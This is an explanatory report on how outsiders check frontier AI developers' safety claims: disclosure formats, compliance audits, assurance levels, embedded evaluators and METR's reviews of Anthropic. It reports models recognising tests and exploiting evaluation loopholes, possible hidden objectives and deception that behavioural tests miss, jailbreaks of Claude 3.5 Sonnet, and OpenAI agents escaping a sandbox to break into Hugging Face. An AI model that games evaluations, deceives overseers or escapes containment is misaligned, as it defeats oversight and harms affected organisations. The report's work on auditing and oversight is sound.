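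This method, called difference-in-differences, helps separate the law's effect from trends that affected everyone. If British companies had cut emissions by 12% and the others by 4%, for example, the researchers would credit the law with the difference of 8 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups' emissions would have followed the same trend without the law. The researchers found no significant change in the British companies' gross margins, so the cuts don't appear to have been very costly.

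The emissions data came from the EU's carbon market, which already published figures for individual plants. A determined reader could therefore have found much of this information before 2013. If the law still made a difference, it probably did so by bringing the figures together in a document that investors and executives read. That would be some reason to think a common format could help even when companies have already disclosed the facts somewhere.

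An American study found an effect of almost the same size. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires thousands of large industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions, and the government publishes the results. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% after the data became public. The evidence suggested that companies used the figures to compare themselves with their peers. They also seemed to worry that future laws would limit emissions, which gave them a reason to check whether they were behind.

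An 8% cut is worth having, but there are reasons to doubt that AI reporting would have a similar effect. Both carbon programmes were compulsory, whereas companies that expect to look bad can ignore a voluntary questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that voluntarily set emissions targets and then missed them faced almost no consequences. If Tomar is right about why the American programme worked, comparability was also essential. A factory manager can see that a similar plant emits 20% less per tonne of cement, but the head of safety at an AI company can't learn anything so definite from a competitor's Hiroshima answers.

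Factories that learned they were behind also had well-understood ways to improve, such as using less fuel, which can save money. An AI developer in the same position may not know which safeguard would reduce the risk most, and the safeguard might delay a valuable product. Finally, a developer could improve its figures by reporting more tests without making its models any safer, whereas a factory that actually cuts its emissions does less harm.

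*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests a different way for disclosure to affect conduct, through market pressure. If AI companies reported their risks in a standard form, insurers could charge careful companies less, customers could make safety a condition of buying, and investors could avoid companies that looked reckless. The paper compares this to commercial property, where rising premiums led some owners to install new roofs. Its evidence comes from other industries, so its account of AI is still theoretical. Insurance also works best for losses that are common enough to price. Insurers have records of thousands of damaged roofs but no such record of AI catastrophes, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt them.

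### Objections to a common format

**Companies may treat the form as a box-ticking exercise.** Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that readers and companies might come to see the reports as one more compliance task or a public relations opportunity. Some smaller firms had already mixed promotional material into their answers. The second version of the form has many tick boxes, which could make this problem worse.

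The obvious remedy is to ask for information that is harder to produce without doing the work. A company can answer "Do you use independent red-teamers?" by ticking a box. To answer "How many days did independent red-teamers have with the final version of your latest model, and where can we read their findings?", it needs to have hired some. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding numbers, and asking whether anyone independent has audited parts of a report, who did so and what they found. Companies may resist, and those that fear ranking badly have reason to prefer essay questions. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants, they heard objections to scoring or ranking the reports.

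**A standard might lock in immature measures.** According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes testing before release less reliable. If a common format had required every developer to report its score on a particular test in 2024, developers might still be optimising for it after it had stopped revealing much.

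This is a good argument against standardising the tests themselves. It is much weaker against a format like STREAM, because readers want to know the number of attempts and the human baseline whichever test a developer uses. The less reliable the tests are, the more readers need to know how a developer ran them. A format can also change, as the Hiroshima questionnaire did after its first round.

Each change to the questions also makes it harder to follow a company over time. The new indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index may have improved it, but they left readers unsure how much transparency had really fallen. One solution would be to keep a small core of questions unchanged for several years and revise the rest freely. If a core question had to change, companies could answer both the old and new versions once, so that readers could compare answers from before and after the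 change.

**Detailed reports could reveal dangerous or valuable information.** A thorough account of a biological weapons test might teach someone how to make one, and details of training methods would help competitors. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sending different information to different readers. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details about how companies develop and deploy their models. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, but developers would have to contribute their own reports to receive anyone else's.

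The proposal rewards companies for taking part, which the Hiroshima framework hardly does. Its main difficulty is deciding which category a piece of information belongs in. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions. Other developers should hear about the technique because it is a safeguard, but it can also make the model more useful, so the company may want to keep it to itself. The proposal would also be demanding for governments, which would need secure systems to protect the reports and staff who could understand them.

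Readers without privileged access would still have to rely on what companies chose to publish. They could benefit if the experts or officials who saw the full reports were allowed to say publicly whether the published version was accurate. A company could then keep its biological test questions secret while an outside reviewer confirmed the model's score, the number of attempts and the test conditions.

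## How would an independent review of a company's commitments work?

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review checks whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. A company can pass one and fail the other, so readers need to know which kind of review was done to understand what "independently reviewed" means.

Suppose a framework promises that staff will spend at least an hour testing each new model for help with biological weapons, and that the chief executive will read the results before release. A reviewer finds a test log and a signature for every model, so the company passes its compliance review. But the framework would fail any serious adequacy review, because an hour of testing would miss a great deal and the chief executive could still release a model that did alarmingly well on the test. A company can also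 fail a compliance review over a breach that doesn't weaken its testing. Anthropic broke its own rule in 2024 by finishing its evaluations three days late, but it thought the extra time had improved the results.

A compliance reviewer compares an AI developer's conduct with a document the developer wrote, so the developer can make the review easier to pass by promising less. Financial auditors have less trouble with this because companies don't write their own accounting standards. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that reviews of very vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise. They suggest that reviewers identify commitments that need clearer definitions, which would at least show readers where passing the review means little.

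Adequacy reviews are harder because the reviewer needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to compare a company's conduct with regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own policies. They concede that nobody has yet written detailed criteria that the whole field accepts.

### Six choices in designing a review

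Homewood and colleagues break the design of a compliance review into six questions and suggest three levels of ambition for each. In the table, the "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and a "control" is a specific policy, process or technical measure for managing a risk.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
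| From what information? | High-level records, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Those records, documents about procedures, and staff interviews | All of these, plus records of daily work and technical systems |
| By what method? | Grade the framework as written | Check a short list of controls | Check a detailed list of controls |
| What does the company publish? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary, with detailed results for the same groups |
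| What follows from a failure? | No delays | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until it complies in more areas |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

No type of firm has all the skills needed to review a company's commitments. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier AI but lack that experience. Law firms are good at internal investigations, and legal privilege can protect what they find, but it could also help a company keep bad news from the public. Hiring two firms together would fill the gaps, but it would cost more and risk leaving neither feeling responsible for the result.

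A reviewer can draw only the conclusions that its access to information supports. Board minutes can show that directors approved a rule, but the reviewer needs emails, logs or interviews to find out whether engineers followed it. Interviews can mislead, because employees may fear retaliation or have a financial interest in the next release going ahead. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, whistleblower protections and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow staff to say.

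The timing of a review also affects behaviour. If staff know that reviewers come every March, they may follow the rules most carefully in March. A company could tie reviews to major releases, so that staff are most careful when it matters most, but companies are likely to resist this because a bad finding might delay a launch. If a company can choose any date, it can wait until its records look good.

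Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the two less ambitious versions for a first review. The minimalist version would tell outsiders very little. An accounting firm would read some organisation charts and board minutes, and the company would announce that a review had taken place, possibly without giving the result. Similarly, an international association of nuclear operators reviews power plants and keeps its findings confidential. But government inspectors also oversee those plants, so the public doesn't depend on the association's reviews alone.

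### From one clause to a list of controls

Grading a framework as written leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation, so Homewood and colleagues prefer to translate each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". In their invented example, a framework says that the safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, must remain accurate after the model's release. The table lists their five controls for this commitment and evidence that could show whether each one is met.

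| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Two members of the team are responsible for monitoring the safety case | An organisation chart that names them, and interviews about what they last checked |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol, plus the message thread from a real incident or a practice run |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | A sample of complaints, traced from arrival to decision |
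| The company reviews its threat model (its account of how the AI model could cause harm) every quarter | Four dated reports from the past year |
| The team meets to check the safety case after each release | Deployment logs showing every release, matched against notes from the meetings |

For the last control, the reviewer needs to take the list of releases from the deployment logs. Someone who looked only at the meeting notes would miss any meetings the team skipped.

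Sampling can also miss a lapse. Suppose there were 12 releases in a year and the team skipped the meeting for one of them. A reviewer who checks 4 releases at random has a 1 in 3 chance of picking the one with no meeting. Checking all 12 wouldn't take much longer, but a reviewer can't interview every employee or trace every complaint.

The company, or a firm it hires, would draw up the controls before the review, which gives the company another chance to make the review easy. For instance, it could replace "review the threat model every quarter" with "have a threat model" and pass with a document nobody had opened in two years. A careful reviewer would therefore check that the controls cover what the clause promises before testing them.

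Even a company that passed all five controls could have an inaccurate safety case. The controls show that people looked for problems, but they might have looked in the wrong places or explained away what they found.

### How much did the reviewer see?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how thorough a review was. One reviewer might spend three weeks testing a chatbot and another two years inside the company, and both could report that the company had kept its promises.

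| Level | What the reviewer sees | What it takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | One system, tested from outside over weeks or a few months, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says, including what it says about training | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several systems over months; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the reviewer | $1 million or more |
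| 3: high | Any system, process or decision over several years, including model weights and training data | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

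The level describes how confident the reviewer can be, whatever the conclusion. In a level 3 review, the reviewer could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

A level 1 review can be right about the system it examined and still mislead readers about the company. A reviewer might find that a public chatbot refuses every dangerous request, while employees use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". At level 2, the reviewer looks at several systems, reruns some of the company's tests to see whether it reported the results fairly, and checks that the model under review is the one customers use. A level 2 reviewer could probably also check whether the company keeps some promises that outsiders can't observe, such as limiting access to its model weights.

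In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level reached in practice. Outside evaluators usually tested models through an API, a connection that lets them send prompts and read the answers. They rarely got access more than a few weeks before a launch, and rarely or never saw training data or the model's internal workings. Companies also decided whether to give evaluators access and negotiated what they could publish. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, which they estimated would be achievable by early to mid-2026.

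Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, mainly because a reviewer would have to show that the company hadn't left out anything important. This is hard to show because an employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry model weights out of the building on a USB stick. One partial solution is to account for all the company's computing power. But even if a company could explain 97% of the work that 100,000 chips did in a year, the unexplained 3% would equal a full year's work by 3,000 chips. The gap could be due to sloppy records, or the work could have gone into a model that nobody told the reviewer about.

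The reviewer would also have to keep watching, since a company could change something important the day after a review. It would need to see sensitive material without creating new ways for that material to leak. Zero-knowledge proofs, a promising tool from cryptography, let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing to be practical for frontier models. Simpler options include paying whistleblowers for information and placing auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at the largest banks. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

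Experience with financial auditing suggests that readers will need the labels. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a poor record of catching deliberate deception, yet many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud. A level 1 review of an AI developer would offer much less protection against deception than a financial audit, and a headline that the company had "passed an audit" would hide the difference.

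### Can tests of behaviour show that a danger is absent?

More access to a model doesn't help much if the reviewer uses it only to run more tests of what the model says and does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests, however well designed, can't establish some of the most important safety claims.

Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and they work well for measuring bias or resistance to a specified kind of error. They are not enough when a company claims, or a law requires, that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. A model with a hidden objective could behave perfectly whenever someone is testing it. It would then give the same answers as a model without one, so no test of their answers could tell them apart.

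Seth and Sankarapu also examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, and concluded that most rely on at least one claim that reviewers can't check with the access they normally get. This survey is less convincing than their argument, because they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original texts and describe California's SB 53 as having no civil penalties, although it allows fines of up to $1 million.

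Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that nobody needs certainty. Regulators accept probabilistic evidence for aircraft and medical devices, and testing might expose a model's hidden objective. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a thorough test programme would detect one 90% of the time. A model without one always passes. A pass would then be very useful evidence, because it would lower the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1), or about 1%.

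But if such a model never slips up, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. The reviewer doesn't know which case applies, and the slip rate may fall as models get better at recognising tests. Seth and Sankarapu add that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while nobody has a comparable account of frontier AI.

Perhaps the strongest reply is that a company doesn't have to claim its model has no hidden objective. It could assume the model might have one and promise safeguards that would contain the damage, for example by requiring human approval before the model changes important code. A reviewer could then attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this approach is useful but say it answers a different question, because some laws have requirements about the model itself. That may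 be a reason to change those requirements. The reviewer would still have to judge whether safeguards that survived today's attacks would hold against a more capable model.

To test claims about the model itself, Seth and Sankarapu want reviewers to look inside it. They propose three kinds of evidence, which a company would supply and a reviewer would try to reproduce. For a claim that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, these would be:

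- A linear probe: a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt is one the model should refuse.
- Activation patching: an experiment that replaces the activity in one part of the model with activity from a different prompt. If the model stops refusing, that part probably helps cause the refusals.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the relevant internal pattern appeared during that training.

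The reviewer would work in a sealed computing environment so that the model weights couldn't leak. An independent body or the reviewer would set minimum scores in advance, and the reviewer would publish the outcome even if it couldn't reproduce the company's results.

There is some evidence that this could work. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which linear probes detected 95 to 99% of deceptive responses, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also cite a contest run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals were much better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team with less access. But the organisers knew there was an objective to find. A reviewer who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't be sure whether it has no hidden objective or the tools failed to detect one.

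According to the proposal, the most serious objection to it is that a probe might give the same result every time without measuring what the reviewer thinks it measures. The hope is that agreement between three different methods will reduce this risk. The proposed pilot would cover only claims that a reviewer can test on a prepared set of examples. A claim that a model refuses dangerous requests fits that rule far better than a claim that it has no hidden objectives, so the pilot would start with a much easier problem than the proposal's main concern. The methods are practical today only for models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the proposal describes some of the work as out of reach for frontier models with 405 billion or more.

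For now, a reviewer can honestly report finding no sign of a hidden objective in the tests, but not that the model has none.

### Who pays the reviewer?

In most proposals the company chooses and pays its reviewer, so a reviewer that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The energy company Enron is the standard example from finance. Before it collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron, and it was sometimes checking work it had helped to design.

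AI developers could easily recreate this conflict of interest. The firms that understand frontier models best often test them for the companies that build them, and Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer may go easy on a company that also pays it for other work, including model evaluations. Their own suggestion to pair an accounting firm with an evaluation firm has this problem unless the company hires different evaluators for its tests and the review.

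Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to disclose their financial ties, keep consulting separate, observe a waiting period when staff move between reviewers and AI companies, and avoid depending on any single client. In other fields, a common warning threshold is one client providing 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that reviewed only frontier developers and charged each the same fee would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. Only twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, so the firm would need more than half of them as clients. Specialist firms may have to find other kinds of work or accept a higher limit.

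A more thorough solution is for someone else to pay. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could hire reviewers using a fund that all developers pay into. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Several authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain if the market grows. But the paper also proposes strict limits on how auditors earn money.

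After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The board's record suggests that such a body would help but not solve the problem, since its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and paying too little attention to detail.

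### Secrets and scarce experts

A reviewer who sees how a company protects its models also learns where the protection is weak, which creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite Michel Benaroch's count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers are only one kind of third party, so the figure doesn't show how often they are to blame.

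Companies already let financial auditors see confidential records, and many of the same precautions would work here. A company can require reviewers to read sensitive files on its premises, log every file they open, and divide the material so that no single reviewer sees everything. Reviewers need protection too, because a company that saw their private test questions could train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' confidential information, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

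Expertise may be harder to supply. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that independent organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. AI auditing would have to build its workforce in a few years, whereas financial auditing had more than a century. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting auditors by specialty and letting a lead auditor bring in subcontractors.

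These remedies can conflict with the rules on independence. Many of the people best able to review a frontier developer used to work for one, and some still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under review, but let other experts take part if they disclose what they own. Former employees could also work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. This seems a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, provided the published report says who had a stake in the company.

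### When findings go out of date

A review of an AI model can go out of date much faster than a review of a company's accounts, which describe a period that has ended. Suppose a reviewer concludes in March that a model can't carry out a cyberattack without expert help. If the company gives the model new software tools in April, that conclusion may no longer hold, even though the underlying model is the same.

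Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers use it. If one of those conditions changed, the certificate would be suspended until another review. Reviewers would examine governance and other things that change slowly once or twice a year, do extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and use software to watch for changes in settings and behaviour.

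The difficult part is deciding which changes to a system are big enough to require a new review. Developers adjust their systems constantly, so reviewing every change would be impossible, but a company deciding alone would be tempted to call most changes minor. Automatic monitoring can help by detecting changes the company hasn't mentioned. One early tool, stampr-AI, looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its API. It can alert a reviewer that the model has changed, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the change made it more dangerous.

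A compliance finding can also go out of date when the company rewrites its framework, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard in May 2025. A certificate therefore needs to name the versions of both the framework and the model.

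## What have outside checks established so far?

Outsiders with access to non-public information have confirmed some of what AI developers say about their models, but have confirmed that developers kept very few of their safety commitments. By early December 2026, outsiders had tested many models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and investigated one serious incident. Nobody appears to have published a review of whether a company followed its own safety framework. In most of these checks, the company chose which outsiders got access and had some control over what they published.

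### Tests of a model's abilities

In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test, which examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (The British body is now the AI Security Institute.) According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks but only 36% of the apprentice-level ones. It did worse than human experts on questions about biological research, though it sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software. The testers also found that jailbreaks could make it give "answers that should have been prevented".

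The test confirmed that Anthropic had let outside experts examine the model, one of its 2023 commitments to the White House. The jailbreaks showed a weakness in the safeguards but not a broken promise, because those commitments never specified how hard a model should be to jailbreak.

Non-profits do much of this testing too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' abilities, published between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although companies give it free access to their models.

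For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post, so readers could take it into account, but they could not tell whether it changed what METR wrote.

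Even a generous test of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that staff may use a model inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends on how well the company monitors that use. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it wanted more access for itself, but the point is sound, since an outsider who tests the finished model learns little about what earlier versions did.

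### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. It checks the company's reasoning and evidence as well as what the models can do.

METR's May review (2026) shows how useful this can be. Anthropic had argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR some non-public material for the review, and METR also used what it had seen when it earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the material from the earlier review included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

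METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

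Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that people read the original. That was a good decision, because publishing only the update might have led readers to think Anthropic's first version was sounder than it was.

METR had less access when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's next report, from August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor edits after hearing from the company but didn't change their conclusions. But even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, and outsiders see only the reviews that the company allowed.

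METR has also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the company. A shared exercise makes the four companies easier to compare than separate reviews on different terms would.

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This tested the safeguards themselves, which a reviewer can't do just by reading a risk report.

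### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the company's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". This is probably the closest an outside reviewer with internal access has come to disputing a company's judgement about its own threshold.

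For the other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks interviewing staff and analysing internal data. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

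The best estimate is just below the doubling that Anthropic's policy counts as a "dramatic acceleration", and the interval extends above and below that threshold, so the benchmark scores alone can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that "it looks like" the threshold "has already been crossed", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the duties that follow depend on whether Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold, so METR can't trigger them by disagreeing.

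Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This number deserves much less weight than the benchmark scores because it comes from interviews and informal polls, and METR itself had warned in May that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap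 for others to go faster".

That is a serious argument, and if it's right, publishing the evidence could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR had no product to sell and was willing to disagree with the company. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

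### No published compliance review

By early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor the Emirati company G42 appeared to have published the results of a compliance review. Anthropic has promised to commission a review about once a year but has not promised to publish the results, so it could have kept this commitment without outsiders knowing.

METR's reviews assess Anthropic's argument about risk, not whether its staff followed the policy, so they are not a substitute for a compliance review. METR did find the miscounted survey answer, the kind of lapse a compliance reviewer might find, but it was checking something else at the time.

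### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and reached outside systems. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, then investigated and published their findings in August.

The outside investigation supported the central part of OpenAI's account, that its own agents had carried out the attack. But the investigators had little time to look for anything OpenAI might have missed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less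 reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' analysis often lacked key details or was wrong.

An investigation like this can still establish that something happened, because people can check the records an AI agent finds. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else happened, since nobody checks the records the agents missed.

Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. METR was also investigating those incidents, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

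### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence made outside checks part of a joint pledge. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) As Infosecurity Magazine reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

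1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and ensures that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

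This improves on the Seoul commitments, under which a company could say that outsiders played no part in checking its conduct. But the accord sets no penalty for ignoring it and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard adds that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' dangerous actions, the board committee should make sure the company fixes this, but the company could keep both the finding and the repair secret.

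The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same January date, which is a weaker promise.

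If a company names its auditor, anyone can check whether it met the December deadline, but it is harder to judge whether the auditor is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it could profit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair when each company can choose its own auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

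On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay to host embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge that month. Both companies then had to negotiate terms, and Reuters reported that they had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

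The table compares three of the agreements that followed. Anthropic announced METR's in October, and the other two date from November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information relevant to agreed safety claims, models and periods; staff chosen by OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
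| Company's control over the report | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can list what it requested and what OpenAI refused |

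Some of OpenAI's restrictions could keep important findings from the public. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users but the released models didn't, it could publish only the finding about the released models. It would have to give the finding about the internal model to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

Apollo faces a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system had been off for a week. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo couldn't find the logs, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's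 conclusions.

OpenAI has two other assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is less useful for checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

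These agreements don't yet fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce, the evaluator, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge. OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which require much less access.

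OpenAI fired three employees in October over how they had handled sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article, reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from interviews if staff think they could be fired for being candid.

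Anthropic gives METR better terms than it gives its other evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

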